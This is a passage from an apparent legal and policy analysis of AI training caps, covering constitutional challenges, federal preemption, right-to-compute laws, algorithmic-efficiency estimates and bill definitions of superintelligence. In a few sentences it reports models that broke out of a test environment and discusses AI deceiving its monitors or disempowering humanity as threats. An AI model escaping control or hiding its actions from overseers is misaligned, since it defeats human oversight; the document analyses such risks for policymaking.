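The government could therefore argue that training is conduct, with no more First Amendment protection than running a factory. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop New York from closing an adult bookstore where officials had found prostitution. Closing the store also stopped it from selling books, but the state was acting against the prostitution.

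A developer could answer with *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publishers used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974. Although buying ink expresses nothing, the Supreme Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press and, within the press, a few large newspapers. Computing power is an input to a language model as ink is to a newspaper, and a cap at 10^25 operations would also affect only a few large companies. The cap would presumably single out AI training too, since a weather service could still use just as many operations on a forecast made without AI.

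This comparison depends on treating a model's output as speech, and courts have not settled whether it is. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The cases also differ because Minnesota had no good reason to tax ink differently from other goods, whereas Congress could justify treating AI differently from weather forecasting on the grounds that AI systems break into computers. A court could reasonably go either way, so the government would be wise to prepare for the intermediate test.

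### A cap under the intermediate test

In 1966, David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. Congress had made it a crime to destroy the cards, and a jury convicted him. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and explained when a law aimed at conduct may also restrict expression:

- The government must have the power to pass the law.
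- The law must further an important public interest.
- That interest must have nothing to do with suppressing expression.
- The law must restrict expression no more than the interest requires.

Later cases relaxed the last condition. The government does not have to choose the mildest measure available, but it may not burden substantially more speech than it needs to.

The Supreme Court used this later version in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had effectively banned the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company gave up control of it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the ban restricted speech, and unanimously upheld it. Congress wanted to stop the Chinese government from collecting data on some 170 million American users, a purpose that did not depend on what anyone posted. TikTok suggested milder measures, such as warning users or promising to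 restrict access to their data, but the Court said Congress could reasonably doubt they would work. It also gave weight to Congress's predictions about what China might do.

A compute cap of 10^25 operations should meet the first three conditions. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and preventing a catastrophe is clearly an important interest. The government would have to show that the danger was real, which it need not do under rational-basis review, but the breaches of 2026 would help. A cap applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on chemistry, so it does not depend on the content of anyone's speech.

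The fourth condition is the hardest for the government to meet. A developer would argue that mandatory testing protects the public nearly as well and lets harmless models reach their users. The government would reply that testing can come too late, and cite the Hugging Face breach. The government would also have to give a reason for choosing 10^25 over 10^26, whereas under the lenient test a judge could imagine one for it. Hooker's complaint that existing policies justify neither number would help the developer here, so Congress would have to put its reasons on record if it wanted the cap to survive.

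A temporary pause would probably survive a speech challenge, since it burdens less speech and the government could say it was using the time to develop reliable tests. A permanent cap would be harder to defend, particularly if testing improved. *TikTok* gives the government only limited help. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, and they relied on a foreign adversary's control of the app, which is absent when an American company trains a model in the United States.

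Capability caps could face an even stricter test. The Sanders-Casar bill's forbidden traits include the capacity to deceive humans, and whether a chatbot has deceived someone depends on what it told them. If a court decided that the bill restricted models because of what they communicate, it would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling purpose and no less restrictive way of achieving it. The government could avoid this by defining deception narrowly, for example as hiding a system's actions from the people monitoring it. The ban on helping to design weapons also depends on content, but it might survive strict scrutiny because its purpose is so important. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and still allowed Congress to forbid people to teach terrorist groups how to petition the United Nations.

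### Half-trained models and idle data centers

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. The clearest case is a seizure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a program requiring farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop was a taking. A law that only restricts what owners may do can also be a taking, but usually only if the restriction is severe. The standard example is a law that leaves land with no economic use. In most other cases, courts weigh how much the owner has lost, whether the law upset reasonable expectations about an investment, and what kind of restriction it imposes.

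Owners can lose a great deal under these rules without being paid for it. When Los Angeles banned brickmaking in one part of the city, J. C. Hadacheck said his land fell in value from about $800,000 to $60,000, a loss of more than 92 percent. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1915, and he received no compensation.

The closest case to a pause on AI training is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Building around Lake Tahoe was clouding the water, so the regional agency stopped most new construction on sensitive land for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Landowners argued that a ban on all use of their land, however short, was automatically a taking. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because land recovers its value when a ban ends. It told judges to weigh the circumstances of each case and to be especially skeptical of a moratorium lasting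 more than a year.

Suppose a company is halfway through a training run of 10^26 operations when a pause begins. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, it has spent about $35 million on computing. It could save the half-trained model and finish it later, much as the Tahoe landowners could build later, but the model would lose value during the pause. If the cost of training a model of the same ability halved every year (an invented rate), repeating the work after two years would cost about $9 million, so the saved model would be worth about a quarter of what the company had spent. The company's case is therefore stronger than the landowners', because their land did not go out of date.

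The company would probably still lose. Hadacheck's loss was larger. Courts also usually compare a loss with the value of the whole property, which might include everything else the company could do with the model and its training software. The Supreme Court has also said that owners of movable commercial property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. A company that began its training run after Congress started debating a pause would have an even weaker claim.

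A data center has more uses than a half-trained model does. Under a compute cap, the data center's owner could still train smaller models, run existing ones for customers or rent out the chips. If chips lose their value evenly over five years, a 32-month pause would take up about 53 percent of their useful life, but the owner would lose that share of their value only if the chips stood idle. Sanders's separate moratorium on building data centers would be more like the ban at Lake Tahoe, because an owner stopped halfway through construction might have no immediate use for the building. The moratorium also has no fixed end date.

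The Sanders-Casar bill goes further by forbidding anyone to possess a system with one of the listed traits. That looks more like a seizure, because a company might have to delete a model it had lawfully trained. But governments have long banned the possession of dangerous goods without compensating the owners. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), the Fourth Circuit rejected claims from people who had to give up devices that make rifles fire faster under a new Maryland law. One judge dissented on this point, and the Supreme Court has not settled it.

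If a developer won a takings claim, the government would normally owe it compensation, and Congress could keep the cap by paying. A legislature could reduce these claims by letting developers finish training runs already under way, but announcing that rule in advance would encourage them to start large runs before the deadline.

### State caps and federal law

The Constitution makes valid federal law superior to state law. Congress can displace state rules by saying so in a statute, or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. Federal law also overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

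In 1976, California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government had an approved way to dispose of their most radioactive waste permanently. Two utilities sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act reserved nuclear safety for the federal government. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed on that point, so a halt imposed for safety would have been invalid. But the Court upheld California's halt because the state had given an economic reason, and federal law left the states to decide whether power plants made economic sense. California's concern was that with nowhere to put the waste, plants might have to shut down and customers would bear the cost. The justices declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons.

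A state that wanted to cap AI training today would not need an economic reason, because no federal statute reserves AI safety for the federal government. If Congress passed one, the state might instead say that the cap protects customers from higher electricity bills. That would be a weak justification for limiting operations. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses about 10 gigawatt-hours, as much as a 100-megawatt data center uses in about four days whatever it is computing. A limit on electricity would protect customers much better. If Congress expressly barred state limits on training, the cap would be preempted no matter what reason the state gave.

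Congress had not done so by early December 2026, although there had been several attempts:

| Measure | Effect on a state compute cap | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Would have blocked enforcement | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Invites lawsuits and threatens some federal funds | In force, but it cannot repeal a state law |
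| Federal Trade Commission policy statement (July 2026) | Argues that some state AI laws conflict with federal law | Proposed |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Would block it for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, original text (July 2026) | Would block state permits to train; effect on a flat ban unclear | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised plan (November 2026) | Would leave stricter state laws in place | No text by 29 November |

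The executive order set up a Justice Department group to sue states over their AI laws and cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband program. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president cannot eliminate state laws this way. He is right that the order does not itself repeal anything, but it can still pressure states. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled.

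The administration has also stopped a bill without going to court. In February 2026, it told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill would have required only safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate. A state trying to ban large training runs could expect at least as much opposition.

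The June draft would have the clearest effect on a cap, because it would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, 2026), and a compute cap is such a law. The bar would end after three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, and would not apply to general laws or rules on how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could also displace three existing state laws on frontier developers.

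The narrower FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing risks, outside audits and reporting incidents. The sponsors aimed this at the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The audit category includes any rule about catastrophic risk that makes a developer obtain approval before training a model. A state therefore could not require permits for training runs above 10^25 FLOP to address that risk.

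A flat ban requires no approval, audit or report, so it might survive preemption. But the preemption clause in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, also covers disclosures about how a developer trained a model when they relate to catastrophic risk. A state could then have a ban on large training runs but no power to make companies report the size of their runs. A developer would also argue that a state ban conflicts with the federal plan, which lets companies train large models under supervision. The preemption clause has no expiration date, unlike the June draft's.

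Trahan proposed in November to turn the clause into a minimum, so that states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If her version passed, the legal dispute would shift to whether a cap counts as "more protective". Someone worried about catastrophe would clearly say it does, but a company might argue that a ban on useful medical models protects nobody.

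The technology industry wants one national rule. Its trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that displacing state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast people adopt AI. Opponents of a freeze on state laws worry that states could not respond to new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, they would be 64 times bigger after three years.

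### Right-to-compute laws

Some states are limiting their own power to restrict computing. Montana's governor signed the first right-to-compute law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The law requires a restriction to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test is close to the strict scrutiny that courts apply to laws restricting speech because of its content, but it covers anyone's use of a computer, whether expressive or not.

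The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the state cannot serve by less restrictive means. Its examples include fighting fraud, protecting children from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances from data centers. The list doesn't mention preventing an AI catastrophe, but it is not exhaustive, and a court would surely accept that as a compelling interest.

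A county that banned training above 10^25 operations would have much more trouble showing that the ban was necessary. A developer could name several milder measures, such as safety tests or stronger protection against theft. It could also point out that a company could train the same model in Wyoming, where its escape would threaten Montanans just as much. The county might argue that training above its limit was no longer a "lawful purpose", so the law did not apply. But a government could justify any restriction that way, and the right would then protect nothing.

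Supporters of the test say the government should bear the burden of proof. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, wrote of a similar bill in Ohio that "the government must justify restrictions, not the other way around", as quoted in Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*. But requiring proof that a restriction is necessary favors waiting, which supporters of a cap most want to avoid.

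The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, listed bills from the 2026 sessions in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina. It also says Montana's law requires a shutdown mechanism for AI, but the enacted text requires only a risk-management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure.

A legislature can amend such a statute, but some New Hampshire legislators want to put the right in the state constitution, where an ordinary law could not remove it. Montana's legislature instead declared that the right follows from the protections for property and expression already in its constitution. If Montana's courts agreed, the legislature itself would have to meet the test. A state constitutional right would still not stop a national cap, because federal law prevails over state constitutions too.

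### Why exemptions matter more in court under a stricter test

Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not burden such commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981) shows how a limit can fail on this ground. Iowa banned most 65-foot trucks with two trailers but allowed 60-foot doubles and 55-foot trucks with a single trailer. Nearly all the surrounding states allowed the longer doubles. Consolidated, a national trucking company, had to use smaller trucks across Iowa, swap trailers at the border or drive around the state.

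Iowa said the limit prevented accidents. After a long trial, the judge found that 65-foot doubles were about as safe as the trucks Iowa allowed. The ban might even have caused accidents, because trucking companies had to make more trips with smaller trucks or drive extra miles on detours.

The law also let cities on Iowa's border admit the longer trucks, so they could keep trade with their neighbors. Iowa truck makers could get permits to ship trucks as long as 70 feet. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for four justices, thought these exemptions weakened Iowa's claim to deference, because they gave Iowans many of the benefits of long trucks while sending much of the through traffic to other states. Two more justices agreed that the law was invalid, mainly because they thought Iowa's real purpose was to keep that traffic out. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with two others, replied that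 any length limit is somewhat arbitrary and that judges should not second-guess one adopted for safety.

Under rational-basis review, Rehnquist's answer would normally win, and exemptions would rarely put a law at risk, as in *Williamson v. Lee Optical*. In *Kassel*, however, the exemptions became evidence about whether the state believed its own safety argument.

Suppose Oregon banned training above 10^25 operations but exempted companies headquartered in the state. The exemption would openly discriminate against out-of-state companies, which courts almost never allow, and a large model trained by an Oregon company would be no less likely to escape. An exemption for any company that promised to create 500 jobs in Oregon would formally be open to out-of-state companies, but a court could still ask why a promise of jobs would justify exempting a company from a ban meant to prevent a serious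 danger.

Oregon would be much safer legally with a cap that applied to everyone. Companies could train elsewhere, so the burden on interstate commerce would be modest. The state might even be able to ban the sale in Oregon of models that were trained above the limit in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the pork sold there came from other states.

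*Kassel* does not apply to a cap passed by Congress, because Congress is free to burden interstate commerce. But exemptions could still make a national cap harder to defend against a free-speech challenge. Minnesota's ink tax failed partly because its exemption left only a few newspapers paying it. In *TikTok*, however, the Supreme Court let Congress act against one app while leaving alone others that collected similar data, since the government need not solve a whole problem at once.

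A court would probably accept an exemption that followed from the reason for the cap, such as one for safety research in an isolated government laboratory. It would be much more suspicious if Congress exempted newspapers and film studios but not social-media companies. That would favor some speakers over others, and the newspapers' models could escape just as easily.

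## Whether a fixed compute number keeps its meaning

If Congress capped AI training at 10^25 operations and the courts upheld the cap, developers could still train more capable systems under it each year, because they keep learning to get the same ability from less computing. Researchers call this gain algorithmic efficiency, although part of it comes from better training data.

### What the cap permits after three years

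If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years a cap of C operations permits what once took:

C × g^t

With g = 3, a cap of 10^25 operations permits, after one year, a model that used to take 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and after three years, one that used to take 27 times the cap. To hold the permitted model's ability constant over those three years, lawmakers would have to divide the cap by 27. The table adds two faster rates that researchers have also proposed.

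| Yearly gain in efficiency | After three years, a cap of 10^25 permits what once took | Cap that would hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10^30 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

Even at the slowest rate, the cap would soon permit systems that once needed more than 10^26 operations. At the fastest rate, lawmakers who wanted to keep the permitted level of ability constant would need a cap that a single chip, running at the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, could reach in about 32 hours. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips instead of data centers.

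### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The rate of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study of hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 that covers only pre-training. Using updated data, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this estimate a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Anson Ho, who wrote that review and worked on the study, accepts the serious criticism that the study assumed every company had equally good methods at any given time. If that assumption is wrong, the true rate could be much slower or faster. Still, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two other estimates close to 3, a guess by Amodei of about 4 times a year and a study of falling AI prices that found about 3.

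Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single ability score for each model, and then estimated two numbers:

- When methods stay the same, a model's score rises by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute.
- Leading models improved by 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute explains.

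The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times. The 0.168 is the less reliable number because it comes from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Calculated separately, the three generations give yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20 times, and the researchers do not know why the third is so much higher. Their full range for the yearly gain is 1 to 50 times.

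The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. For each of several ability levels, he found the least compute any developer had used to reach it and measured how quickly that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The yearly reduction ranged from a factor of about 2 to about 30,000, depending on the level. The average, using his subjective weights, was nearly 60, and the median was 16.

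A few unusual models can distort this method. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after xAI released Grok 3, and it reached the same ability level with much less estimated compute. Scher points out that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. When he left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. His best estimate is a factor of about 20 a year rather than 60, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

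Scher also measured something different from the other two studies. His rate is for catching up, which later developers can do faster because they know what is possible and can learn from existing models. The other studies try to measure how quickly the best methods improve. Both rates matter for a cap, because the first indicates how soon developers below it could match the larger models that already exist, and the second how soon they could surpass them.

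Epoch AI's review gives a rough guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. At that rate, after three years a cap of 10^25 operations would allow models as capable as those that once took 10^28. Even at a factor of 2 a year, it would allow models as capable as those that once took 8 × 10^25.

### Too many models for a trigger, too much ability for a cap

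A fixed number also goes out of date when used as a trigger threshold, but in the opposite direction. The table gives the yearly middle estimates from Kumar and Manning's forecast, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
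| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

By the middle estimates, 22 more models will cross 10^25 in 2025 and 48 more in 2028. An agency that had to review each one would need about twice as many reviewers in 2028 as in 2025, and many of the later models would be far behind the best. Kumar and Manning checked their method by reproducing the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell within their interval. But they had fitted the method to data from those same years, so this is a weak test of how well it predicts the future.

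More models cross a fixed compute threshold each year because companies spend more on computing. A fixed cap also weakens over time because the same amount of computing produces more capable models. A regulator who wants to examine only the leading models must therefore raise the threshold, while a legislature that wants to keep the same abilities out of reach must lower the cap.

This is awkward for the Sanders-Casar bill, which uses a single number for both purposes. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the number each year during the pause, but the growing count of models is a reason to raise it under the licensing system that follows.

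### Newer models that needed less compute

Developers no longer need a larger training run to produce a better model. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier in 2025. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, and GPT-5, at its highest setting, scores 2.65. More than half of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore came after GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 also performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

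Two models from Alibaba show how this could affect a cap. In 2025, the company released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. Scher estimates that Alibaba trained the newer model with about 7.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a tenth as many as it used for the older one. The newer model still did better on tests. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations would have forbidden the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

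Developers can also add to a model's abilities outside the training run that the law counts.

Compute is still a useful indicator of ability among models of about the same age. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, so a developer using current methods can generally expect a better model from a larger run. But the level of ability that a given number of operations represents changes over time. A threshold of 10^25 operations might be a sensible guide to danger in one year and badly misleading three years later.

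### Lowering the cap every year

Supporters know that a fixed cap weakens over time. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to lower the limit once developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. Barnett is another MIRI researcher who helped draft the treaty, which lets its members change the thresholds.

To lower the cap by the right amount, officials need to know the rate of progress. If they assumed a threefold yearly gain and the true gain was sixfold, the cap would be eight times too high after three years. If they assumed a 20-fold gain and the true gain was threefold, the cap would be about 300 times too low and would ban many harmless models. Officials could test new models trained just below the cap and adjust it based on the results, but only after somebody had trained those models.

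A lower cap is also harder to enforce. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after about two and a half years developers could use fewer than 10^22 operations to do a training run that now takes 10^24. Runs below 10^22 are unmonitored under the MIRI draft. If efficiency improved threefold each year, reaching that point would take a little over four years.

The draft also allows anyone to keep up to 16 advanced chips outside monitored data centers. At the speed Meta reported, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 50 days. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller groups of chips, which many more people own. Barnett accepts that limits based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous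 model.

### Restricting research on algorithms

The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit work that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

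He gives one reason the limits could work: fairly few people can make real advances at the frontier, so other governments might notice if a country recruited many of them for a secret program. But researchers can move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a government may be as unwilling to let inspectors into a classified research program as into a military data center.

It would also be hard to decide which research to forbid. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better training data. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, China's DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, would be a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not differ nearly that much. If data explains a large part of the gain, a ban limited to new algorithms would miss that part. A wider ban might cover people who filter web pages or write practice problems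 for models.

Chip monitoring would not reveal the smallest experiments either. One of Meta's chips could perform 10^18 operations in about 42 minutes, and monitoring under the MIRI draft starts at 10,000 times that many operations. In the United States, a ban on publishing new methods would also restrict speech much more directly than a cap does.

### Whether progress would slow without larger training runs

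A cap might slow algorithmic progress even if researchers could study whatever they liked. The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which compared small language models trained with and without several of the main improvements of the past decade. In these small runs, the improvements together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the paper did not test brought the total to less than a factor of 100. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* had put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

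Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the size of the training runs. The Transformer, the design used in today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM it replaced to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending that trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold reduction. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

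On this account, much of the apparent progress came from using a few good ideas in ever larger runs. If a cap stopped runs from growing, those gains would stop growing too. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress. They add that developers may need large runs even to find out which methods work best at large scale.

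The evidence is suggestive but limited. The largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend to 10,000 times that much compute. The study also excludes post-training, where developers have made much of their recent progress. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains depend on larger runs.

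A cap of 10^25 operations would also allow many experiments. With the compute of one run at the limit, a company could carry out a thousand runs of 10^22 operations. Some ideas that work in small runs now fail in large ones, but under a cap an idea would only have to work up to the limit, and developers could lawfully test it there. They would have a strong reason to look for more efficient methods, because efficiency would be one of the few lawful ways left to improve a model. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that even existing thresholds may lead developers toward designs that need less compute.

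So progress would probably slow but not stop. If efficiency gains slowed to a doubling each year, a cap of 10^25 operations would, after ten years, allow training that once took about 10^28.

AI systems that do research themselves could speed it up again. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of simulations. The result depended mostly on the rate of efficiency gains. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. But the model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would hold research back, and a cap would create that shortage. The simulations therefore probably overstate the danger under a cap, but they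 give supporters a reason to act before AI can do most of the research, because restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less after that.

### Accepting a delay

Many supporters do not expect a cap to last forever. Scher and colleagues concede that models trained at the limit they propose will become more capable over time, perhaps much more. They want to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

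How long a cap would delay a dangerous system depends heavily on the rate of progress. Suppose that such a system would take 10^30 operations to train with today's methods (an invented figure), that the largest current run uses 10^27, and that training runs would grow fourfold each year without a cap. The table shows how long it would take to reach the dangerous level.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | With no cap | With a cap of 10^25 |
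|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.8 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 years | 6.4 years |
| 60 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |

The cap delays the dangerous system by nearly eight years at the slowest rate, about four at the middle rate and a year and a half at the fastest. Lowering the cap from 10^25 to MIRI's 10^24 would add only 1.3 years at a sixfold yearly gain.

The value of such a delay depends on what people do with it. Four years might be enough to develop reliable safety tests or negotiate inspections with China. But training methods would keep getting more efficient, and companies would still have their chips. If a government then lifted the cap before the safety problem was solved, developers could apply four years of better methods to very large training runs at once, and AI ability could jump more suddenly than if there had been no cap.

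A delay of decades would require progress much slower than any of the three rates. In the example, a limit of 10^24 would hold for 20 years only if efficiency no more than doubled each year. Governments would have to restrict research well enough to keep progress that slow, or keep lowering the limit.

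## Whether a capability can be a legal limit

A capability cap does not weaken as algorithms improve, but lawmakers have to describe the forbidden ability clearly enough for developers to recognize it, and someone has to be able to measure it. Senators have tried to describe systems with such abilities in three bills, and the sponsors of one changed its wording within three weeks.

### Four definitions

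A criminal law on superintelligence needs its own definition of the term. According to Common Dreams, Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that US government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so in official papers the term may come to mean any AI.

Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence". The sponsors' release on the introduced bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and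 jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's phrase as most domains or tasks.

According to the text published by the U.S. Congress, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, sets three conditions that an AI must meet together: it works autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, matches or exceeds people in most domains or tasks, and can potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, leaves out the comparison with people. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the act covers a model that performs well, or that somebody could modify to perform well, on tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

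| Text | Ability it describes | Legal effect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds people in a broad range of domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity | Permanent ban | A new federal agency |
| Sanders-Casar bill as introduced | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban | The new department, and a jury in a criminal trial |
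| S. 2938 | All three traits: autonomy, human-level ability in most domains or tasks, and possible self-modification | Study and advice to Congress | The Secretary of Energy |
| S. 5061 | High performance on tasks that pose serious risks | Government access 21 days before release | A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the tests |

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters most for a system that is about as good as a person at everything and better at nothing. The September summary would ban such a system, but the introduced bill would ban it only if it could disempower humanity. Replacing "a broad range" with "most" narrows the ban further, since a system that beat people in 40 fields out of 100 would beat them in a broad range of fields but not in most.

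None of these definitions specifies which people to compare the system with. A model might draft contracts better than most adults but worse than most contract lawyers. The result also depends on how officials divide up human work. Suppose they list 100 tasks in ten domains, and a model beats people in four of the domains. If those four contain 60 of the tasks, the model beats people in most tasks but not in most domains.

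OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced his ban. According to Axios, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Roll Call describes as AI that could equal human reasoning. Brockman had an obvious reason to praise a new product, but if he was right, Astra arguably fell under the September summary on release, though it might still fall outside the introduced bill's general definition. Under S. 2938, Astra would also have to show the other two traits. The models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July escaped human control, but not by modifying themselves.

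Warner's definition would probably cover Astra because of its hacking ability. It could also cover a small model that can only design dangerous pathogens. Such a model would not count as superintelligence unless it could destroy or disempower humanity.

Warner's bill has the vaguest test of ability, but its consequences are fairly mild. A covered developer would have to give the National Security Agency a working copy of its model, but would not need approval to release the model or have to fix any fault the agency found. A developer that refused access could have to pay at least $100,000 a day after a seven-day warning. King & Spalding notes that the bill has no procedure for settling disagreements over test results, but a company that lost one would mostly lose some time and secrecy. S. 2938 uses its definition only to help Congress judge how near superintelligence is and how to respond,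 including possible nationalization. An imprecise definition does little damage in a study like that, but it could do much more in the Sanders-Casar bill, which relies on one to impose prison sentences.

### When a criminal law is too vague

Under the guarantee of due process, American courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or that is so loose that police and prosecutors can enforce it as they please.

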